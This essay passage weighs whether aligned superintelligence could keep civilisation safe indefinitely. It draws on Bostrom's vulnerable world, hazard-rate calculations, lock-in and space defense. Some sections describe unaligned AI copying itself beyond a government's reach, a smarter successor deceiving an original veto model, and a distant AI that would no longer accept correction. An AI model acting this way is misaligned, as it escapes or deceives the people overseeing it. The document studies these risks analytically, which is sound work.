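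Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The United States might have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Governments might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using police raids and constant surveillance. Real bombs are much harder to make, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody knew beforehand that they would be.

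His vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
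- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Superintelligence could be a black ball in more than one way. If it became cheap to build, any small group could release an unaligned one, just as anyone could have used the easy bomb. Even if only states could build it, each might feel compelled to strike before its rivals did. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could create this pressure to strike first.

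Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction wouldn't help much. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, about 8,000 people would. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of the plausible range if that range spans three orders of magnitude and 5% if it spans six. By the same reasoning, halving the number of unaligned superintelligences would achieve little if one might be enough to devastate civilisation.

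Bostrom concludes that a general defense needs extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone. At $140 per person, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output.

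Bostrom thinks the world would also need effective global governance, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could leave everyone else exposed. In theory, one superpower could provide this if it became strong enough to impose the arrangement on the rest. He says these powers would protect people against many dangers, but he doesn't recommend them outright and says others must weigh that protection against the harm the powers could do.

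Waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond, since a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build and the danger might come with much less warning. The Cold War is a discouraging example, since both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and still managed only limited disarmament. Hanson (2018), however, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

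As long as a dangerous AI system requires a large data center, defenders can monitor the chips and may not need everyone to wear a camera. If such a system could one day run on a laptop, Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance would fully apply.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

If nobody can defend against a weapon, the only protection is to stop it from spreading, which is an argument for concentrating dangerous capabilities in a central authority. The authority would get them first, and everyone else would use versions it had made safe. A hospital could still have a superhuman medical researcher, for instance, but not one that could design a disease. The United States and China might run this authority together, much as the nuclear powers have tried to keep their weapons from spreading. They would have to be much stronger than everyone else to inspect other countries'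 projects and stop the forbidden ones.

Supporters of this idea can argue that people would live well even under a small ruling group. If superintelligence made the world economy a hundred times larger, the rulers could give everybody else as much as the whole world produces today and still keep 99% for themselves. But the rulers would have to choose to share, and nobody could remove them if they changed their minds.

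Seth Herd, the alignment writer who worries about ruthless actors, also thinks that the only strategy likely to work in the long term is to stop AGI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take over. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's essay, he writes that their proposed defenses could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can outthink and out-invent people. He expects the defenses to add months or years of safety, which might still be crucial.

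### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin wants to avoid such an authority. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better vaccines and more secure software. He thinks people should keep developing technology but choose carefully which kinds. When Buterin discussed the idea with 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First was offering founders of defensive companies twelve weeks of support in return for an option to invest $250,000.

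Buterin takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will lead to a totalitarian world government. If people respond to the risk of extinction by giving one organisation all the power, he says, they create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Dividing the power among many independent defenders avoids this, and an attacker can't disable them all by capturing one headquarters.

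Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against, but he points out that this isn't a solution if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully developed. Buterin's program could work if hardened targets and early warning are enough for survival. But if some attacks can't be stopped once they begin, someone would need the authority to prevent them from starting, even if there were thousands of independent defenders.

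The essay that imagined Countryland and its walls supports some defensive technology, especially in biology, but argues that too many people expect inventions to do what political institutions should do. Countries still need those institutions to win allies, investigate threats and decide when to act against them. Better technology can even make war more likely. A country that can shoot down its rival's missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so the rival may want to strike before the defenses are ready. Countryland could perhaps have protected itself from Stateground's biological weapons more cheaply by making Stateground an ally.

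Diplomacy of this kind is more useful with governments than with an unaligned AI, which may have no interest in being anyone's ally. But defenders would still need institutions to find that AI, agree that it is dangerous and persuade the country hosting it to cooperate, since software patches and air filters can't do any of this.

### The risk of tyranny

An authority able to stop every rival project forever could also stop every attempt to replace it. Bostrom warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone show that there was a better way.

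Whether the protection is worth that risk depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose a central authority would lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 5% but might become a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below about 26%. If the tyranny would be half as bad, the limit is about 53%. Buterin and the supporters of concentration could agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about concentrating power, because they trust central authorities to different degrees.

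Defenders could try to set legal limits on the authority. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, and it doesn't require control over people's opinions or ordinary lives. But legal limits are fragile, because the authority could also use the cameras meant for finding secret weapons laboratories to find meetings of dissidents.

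Dividing the authority may be more reliable. Suppose five governments share the power to shut down AI systems, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the power and a 10% chance of refusing to use it in a real emergency. If any one of them could order a shutdown alone, there would be a 41% chance that at least one wanted to abuse it. If all five had to agree, abuse would be almost impossible, but there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked a necessary shutdown. Requiring three votes would make each risk about 0.9%. This works only if the governments decide independently and can vote before the attacker acts.

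### Who can stop a dangerous system today?

In June 2026, the United States government got two of the world's leading AI models switched off almost immediately. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

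The legal basis was doubtful. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely isn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and that by July 1 it had lifted the controls, which it never explained.

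The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a company that obeys it. But the order governed who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to delete them. It wouldn't have affected an unaligned model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

American officials might also not hear about a dangerous system in time. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) says that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some state laws do. Two federal bills on the subject have stalled. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator. The main federal center for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable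 models in 2025 and British developers released one.

The European Union has clearer powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about how companies secure and monitor their models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

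After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the strongest remedy in the law and says the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Questioning a company is a much weaker step than recalling its model, and even a recall would take the model off the European market without switching it off in an American data center.

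China's government has broad authority over its technology companies. Its internet regulator recently began to require safety tests and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin point out that several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and none specialises in AI safety. In an emergency, officials might first have to work out who was in charge.

So far, governments can do little more across borders than warn each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", which is what the Trump administration now calls AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Two days later, the governments were still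 developing it (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Lee and Hedlin say that AI companies in the two countries don't currently give their governments the information these warnings would require.

A stronger arrangement may be hard to agree on. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, by contrast, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

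Even a working channel wouldn't let one country shut down a system in another. The United Nations Security Council can authorize force against a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If an aligned superintelligence found an unaligned one in a foreign data center, the aligned system's owners would have to persuade that country's government to act, or attack without permission and risk a war.

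## Could the protection last indefinitely?

Governments that stopped every dangerous AI system this year would have to do so again every year after that. Whether aligned superintelligences could help them do this forever depends more on how the risk changes over time than on how low it is at the start.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, provided that none has happened yet. If it is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

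(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the protection has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, people have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A lower constant rate only postpones failure. At one in a million a year, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after a million years and keeps falling.

To have any chance of surviving forever, people need the hazard rate to fall so fast that all the yearly rates, added together without end, come to a finite total. When the rates are small, the chance of surviving forever is about e raised to minus that total. Suppose the rate starts at 1% a year and falls smoothly, halving every decade. The total is then

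0.01 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 0.144

and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%. (If the rate instead stayed level for each decade and then dropped by half, the total would be 0.2 and the chance about 82%.)

A slower fall doesn't work, even if it never stops. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving n years is

99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … = 99 / (99 + n)

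which shrinks towards zero, although each year is safer than the last.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, 1 in 102 and so on | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| The same, plus 0.01% that never goes away | 86% | 78% | 32% | 0 |

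In the last row, the defenders remove almost all the risk but still fail eventually because of the small part they can't remove.

Nobody knows the real hazard rate, and averaging over the possibilities can be misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% a year forever and a 10% chance that it is zero. The average for the first year is 0.9%, and a constant rate of 0.9% would leave about a 0.01% chance of surviving 1,000 years. The true chance is just over 10%, because humanity would almost certainly survive if the rate were zero. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* cites a similar result by the economist Martin Weitzman, that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. Uncertainty about whether permanent protection is possible therefore doesn't imply that protection will certainly fail. Humanity's chance of surviving in the very long run is roughly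 the chance that permanent protection is possible and somebody achieves it.

### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, a place "where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in Aird, 2020, *What is existential security?*). An existential catastrophe in Ord's sense can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. Protection would therefore have failed if a central authority kept everyone alive but under permanent tyranny.

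According to Aird, existential security requires that the yearly risk either keeps falling on average or is extremely low and roughly stable. But a falling risk isn't enough for indefinite protection unless it falls quickly, as the second row of the table shows. With an extremely low, stable risk, protection could last a very long time but not indefinitely, though that might be all anyone needs. A yearly risk of one in a billion would leave about a 99.9% chance of surviving a million years.

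Ord believes humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he predicts that the danger will last no more than a few centuries, because people will either learn enough self-control or destroy themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called such a period the "time of perils". He imagined that many civilisations invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some limit these technologies in time while others perish.

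Optimists about aligned superintelligence can likewise accept that the next few decades will be very dangerous and still hope for lasting safety, as long as the defenders make the risk fall sharply afterwards.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, objects that people who expect such a fall have to explain what would cause it. He begins with a simple model in which the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then

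(1 − r) / r

If civilization faces a 20% risk of destruction every century, the expected number of full centuries it survives is four. If aligned AI removed all the risk in the present century but changed nothing afterwards, that number would rise only to five. With a risk of 0.1% per century, it would be 999. Defeating one unaligned superintelligence would therefore achieve little in the long run if an equally dangerous threat appeared every century.

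The time of perils changes this calculation if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. With a 20% risk per century, people have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, but only an 11% chance of surviving ten and almost no chance of surviving fifty.

Thorstad points out that people who think the present is dangerous usually cite the invention of destructive technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He then examines several reasons for expecting it to fall.

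One possibility is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's population became a world government, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. (For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven.) Such a government might care up to twenty times as much about preventing extinction, but he thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Political systems could also become more patient, but he expects voters to reject a government far more patient than they are.

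The argument from growing wealth is better, in his view. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this idea into an economic model in 2020. In his model, the hazard rate at a given time is

δ × C^ε / H^β

C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling both outputs doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, which halves the risk. In an economy that doubled every decade, risk would then halve every decade, as in the case that leaves an 87% chance of surviving forever. If ε were 2 and β were 1, the same growth would double the risk, and people would have to move more and more workers into safety to stop it rising. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism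 and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, suspects that the model's results depend mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough.

Thorstad replies that new technology causes more of the risk than consumption does, and that the safety sector uses new technology too. For example, better ways of deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but Ord thinks they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Defensive AI has the same problem if, as van Merwijk argues, it needs nearly all the capabilities of an attacker. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that people divide their resources well between consumption and safety, but each country would like the others to pay for safety.

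But Thorstad doesn't answer Bostrom's suggestion that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. He mentions it in a footnote and says that judging it would raise too many questions about AI for one paper.

A superintelligence that stayed aligned would remove some of the obstacles Thorstad describes. It wouldn't face elections or get bored, and it could plan for the next million years if its owners wanted it to. It could also do safety research much faster than people can. Still, anyone who relies on it has to show that it would lower the risk by a large factor and then keep lowering it. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall (2024) agrees that dealing with individual dangers won't solve the problem and suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

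### What could make the risk fall

If new inventions were the main source of danger, discovering every important technology would lower the risk. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people would have drawn all the balls. They would first have to survive every dangerous invention still to come, but they would face no new ones afterwards.

However, the weapons would still exist. If there were a 0.01% chance each year that somebody could use one successfully, humanity would face that risk forever. Completing technology would therefore make humanity permanently safe only if defense had the advantage at the limit of technology or if the defenders could keep the worst weapons out of everyone's hands. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that defense isn't at a substantial disadvantage at that limit, which is encouraging but far too vague to determine a yearly risk.

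The effect of faster research depends on where the danger comes from. If people face a 1% risk each year that they have advanced weapons but no good defenses, shortening that period from 50 years to 10 raises their chance of survival from 61% to 90%. But if each discovery is dangerous in itself, making the same discoveries faster doesn't avoid any of those dangers and leaves less time to prepare for them.

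The aligned defenders could also stop new challengers from appearing, or make each one easier to defeat than the last. If they had a 1% chance of losing the first war, and that chance halved with each later war, they would have about a 98% chance of winning every war. Their odds might improve in this way because they could keep growing while every newcomer had to start from nothing.

Growth can't continue forever, though. Once the defenders have all the energy and materials they can reach, their lead over a new challenger stops increasing, and the risk may stop falling. From then on, they would have to prevent challengers from gathering resources at all. This would be easiest if they controlled every mine, power station and chip factory, as a singleton might.

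Spreading across many settlements could also reduce the risk. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century, independently of the others. People start with one settlement, add another every century and rebuild any they lose. The chance of losing everything is 10% in the first century, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third, and so on. These chances add up to about 11%, so people have about an 89% chance of surviving forever.

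This result would not hold if a single danger could destroy all the settlements at once. If the chance of that were 0.1% per century, people would have only about a 33% chance of surviving 100,000 years. Copies of the same AI might share a hidden flaw that creates such a danger, and spreading them over a thousand planets wouldn't remove it.

### Would the defenders stay aligned?

The longer the defenders keep rivals away, the more the danger comes from the defenders themselves. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want something else or read the old rules differently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and colleagues argue that AGI could make an institution much more stable. The institution could store complicated values digitally, repair any errors in them, and keep copies far enough apart to survive local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe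 or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could then interrupt it.

Error correction works by storing redundant information, and a few extra copies can preserve a file for longer than human beings have existed. In the simplest version, several computers each keep a copy of a file, compare their copies once a year and reset every bit to the value that most copies have. Suppose the file has a billion bits and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. After a million years, a file kept on three computers would have about 3,000 errors. With five computers, the chance of even one error would be about 1%, and with seven it would be about one in 29 million.

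This calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. An intruder who changed the same bit on four of the seven computers would win the vote, and the system would then overwrite the three correct copies. The exception for intelligent opponents is therefore important, because unaligned superintelligences are such opponents. *AGI and Lock-in* supports the stability of a singleton without serious rivals much better than the stability of a defensive equilibrium, in which an opponent may be trying to change the defenders' goals at any time.

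Storing a description of an AI's goals doesn't by itself keep the AI aligned. Today's systems don't keep their goals in a file separate from the rest of their thinking; if they did, protecting that file might be enough. Training spreads their tendencies over billions of numbers, which also contain what they know and how they reason, so a system that keeps learning may change its aims along with its abilities.

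In a forum discussion of *The control problem*, one participant proposed that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to remain uncorrupted until the end of the universe. The reply was that this gave error-correcting codes a "magical quality". A code can detect that a bit has changed, but it can't detect that a factory has begun to poison a river if the instructions used to build it contain no errors.

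The defenders could freeze their AI so that it never learned anything new. But a rival could then study it indefinitely, which would make it easy to outwit. They could instead replace it from time to time with a more capable version. If each replacement had a 0.1% chance of being unaligned without anyone noticing, the chance that all of the first 1,000 were aligned would be about 37%.

Old versions might help catch these failures. The defenders could keep an unchanged copy of the first trusted system, run it before each replacement and let it veto the new version. Small changes would be less likely to build up, since each candidate would need the original's approval and not just its predecessor's. However, a candidate far more intelligent than the original might deceive it.

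The protection could fail even if the AI itself never changes. If the AI follows instructions, its behaviour depends on whoever has the right to give them. The first owners may be careful and want to protect everyone, but over a thousand years they will have many successors, and one of these could order the same AI to attack. An AI that shares its first owners' values avoids this problem, but it might go on enforcing those values after everyone else has rejected them.

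### Preserving mistakes

If a civilisation makes its defenders' goals permanent, any mistakes in those goals become permanent too. The bank program that let a customer withdraw −£100 would still have that flaw after a million years of error correction. Moral mistakes could be harder to notice. If people in 1700 had built a defender with permanent goals, it might still be protecting slavery today, and its designers would have considered it a success.

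Preventing every change of values could require extreme measures, such as forbidding any reasoning that might change people's minds about what matters. That would end progress in philosophy. It might also slow science, because people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can decide how to use a new technology safely. For example, the defenders would have to decide whether a copied mind counts as a person before they could know whom to protect.

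Goals that anyone can change have the opposite weakness. Suppose people review the defenders' goals once a century, and manipulators have a 1% chance of controlling each review. Over 10,000 years, the manipulators would have about a 63% chance of controlling at least one.

A compromise would be to fix only a few goals, such as preventing extinction, stopping unauthorised superintelligences and keeping people able to revise everything else. A review that went wrong would then do limited damage, provided that the next one could reverse it. But somebody would have to write these goals correctly the first time. Words such as "extinction" and "people" seem clear now but may not be once minds can copy themselves, merge or run on computers.

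Fixing a few goals also helps only if the defenders can enforce them everywhere. That is already hard on one planet, and it becomes much harder if people settle others.

### Space near the Earth

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. A second planet would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike both planets at about the same time. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad asks whether "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would really stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

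Distances within the solar system are too short to give much protection. Satellites are easy targets because they follow predictable paths and have nothing to hide behind. However, Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit decisively towards defense. An attacker has to destroy a great many of them to cut off communications. Dispersal gives the same advantage on a larger scale, although a superintelligence could presumably build thousands of weapons as easily as a company builds thousands of satellites.

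Space could also make dangerous projects harder to watch. Someone in a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by starting early on a swarm of solar collectors in space. An unaligned system might try this with materials from an asteroid. Defenders would need telescopes and inspectors throughout the solar system before the first such project began.

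### How much warning would distance give?

A weapon that travels more slowly than light gives its target some warning. If the defender sees it at a distance of d light-years, and it travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the warning time in years is

d / v − d

The first term is the weapon's travel time. The second is the time that light takes to bring the news.

| Distance at which the weapon starts | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
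|---|---|---|
| One light-hour (within the solar system) | about 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | about 6 months | about 15 days |
| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | about 280,000 years | about 25,000 years |

These figures hold only if the defender sees the launch. A cold, dark object detected halfway to its target would give half the warning. A laser gives no warning, because light from its firing arrives no sooner than the beam.

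*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that distance favours defenders. Millidge imagines that aligned AIs have settled our galaxy, rogue AIs have settled others, and both sides have reached the limits of technology. He then compares three ways a civilisation in Andromeda could attack an equally powerful one in the Milky Way. He warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

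The attackers could combine the energy of stars across their galaxy into lasers aimed at a region a few hundred kilometres wide. At the power that Millidge assumes, such a beam would deliver enough energy to tear the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. By the time the beam arrived, though, the attackers' information about the target would be five million years old, because light takes 2.5 million years to reach them and their beam takes as long to travel back. They could still predict the position of a star, but a habitat that had changed its speed by just one kilometre per second after they last saw it could be almost 17 light-years from where they expected. 80,000 Hours' *War in space*, a presentation of Millidge's argument, compares the attackers' task to finding a needle in a haystack the size of a galaxy. A defender could therefore survive by moving most of its population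 and machinery away from stars and into billions of wandering habitats.

The attackers could instead fire solid objects at close to the speed of light. These can correct their course, so they are a greater threat to moving habitats. But defenders could deflect them rather than destroy them. A sideways push of one metre per second a year before impact would make an object miss by more than 30,000 kilometres, unless it could steer back. Millidge expects the push to take far less energy than the launch.

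The attackers could also send an invasion fleet. Its ships would have to carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and they would spend perhaps thousands of years braking with their bright exhaust pointed at the defenders, which would make surprise difficult. They would then have to fight millions of light-years from home, while the defenders had their industry nearby.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive and that the attacker would spend more on the war than it could gain. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a review of his physics, accepts that this conclusion may hold but finds mistakes in his reasoning. For instance, Millidge suggests that defenders could shelter from lasers behind a black hole, but black holes bend light inwards and can focus it.

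The conclusion is only about whether a civilisation survives, which is a modest objective. If the attackers launched a trillion objects and the defenders deflected 99.99% of them, 100 million would still get through. A galaxy with many billions of habitats could survive that, but most people who ask whether aligned AI could protect them hope for more than the survival of some people somewhere. The two sides in Millidge's example are also equal. He thinks a young civilisation gathered around its star would be far easier to destroy. Everybody now lives on a single planet, whose orbit is predictable for millions of years.

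### Getting there in time

Thorstad accepts that our distant descendants might be safer if they lived around many stars, because they could have years to prepare when something went wrong elsewhere. He expects settling those stars to take many millennia, too late to end a short time of perils. If the risk were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving a 50-year wait, but less than a 1% chance of surviving a 5,000-year one.

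Superintelligence might shorten the wait considerably. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a civilisation could surround the sun with solar collectors and use about six hours of the sun's output to launch probes towards every galaxy it could ever reach. They assumed fairly conservative technology, with self-copying machines doing most of the work. If they are roughly right, launching the settlement of space could take only decades. The probes would still need years to reach even the nearest stars, and longer to build anything that could defend itself.

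An unaligned superintelligence could launch probes as quickly as an aligned one. If Millidge is right that established defenders are very hard to remove, the side that settles a region first may keep it for good. The advantage of defense in deep space would then protect unaligned settlers as well as aligned ones, and the result might depend mostly on who controlled the solar system when the probes left.

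### War between settlements

Settlers could become enemies even if they all came from an aligned Earth. Thorstad cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres as arguing that space settlement increases existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Torres's picture resembles that of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common government would live in constant fear of each other. Settlements many light-years apart couldn't share an effective government, because an exchange of messages would take decades. Each might suspect the others of preparing an attack and decide to strike first.

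In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls this picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could lead people to delay settling space or never do it. Millidge's analysis gives another reply to Torres, which is that settlements that can't police each other from a distance would also find it hard to conquer each other, and a first strike that left the enemy able to retaliate would gain the attacker very little.

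This reply depends on what the weapons can do. Suppose there are 1,000 settlements, and each has an independent chance of one in 10,000 per year of producing an unaligned superintelligence. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5% per year. Adding settlements makes humanity safer if such a system can destroy only its own settlement, but less safe if it can destroy all of them. Jordan Stone has listed dangers that could threaten an entire galaxy, and says that almost all of them either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. Vacuum decay would be one example, if it is possible. Self-copying machines might be another, although defenders could fight those.

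Aligned systems on Earth couldn't supervise distant settlements closely enough to stop one from building an unaligned superintelligence. If a settlement 50 light-years away began building one, the news would take 50 years to reach Earth and help would take at least another 50 to arrive. Defenders would therefore have to travel with the settlers and act without orders from Earth. They would also have to remain aligned for thousands of years, because a correction sent from Earth might arrive too late or reach an AI that would no longer accept it.
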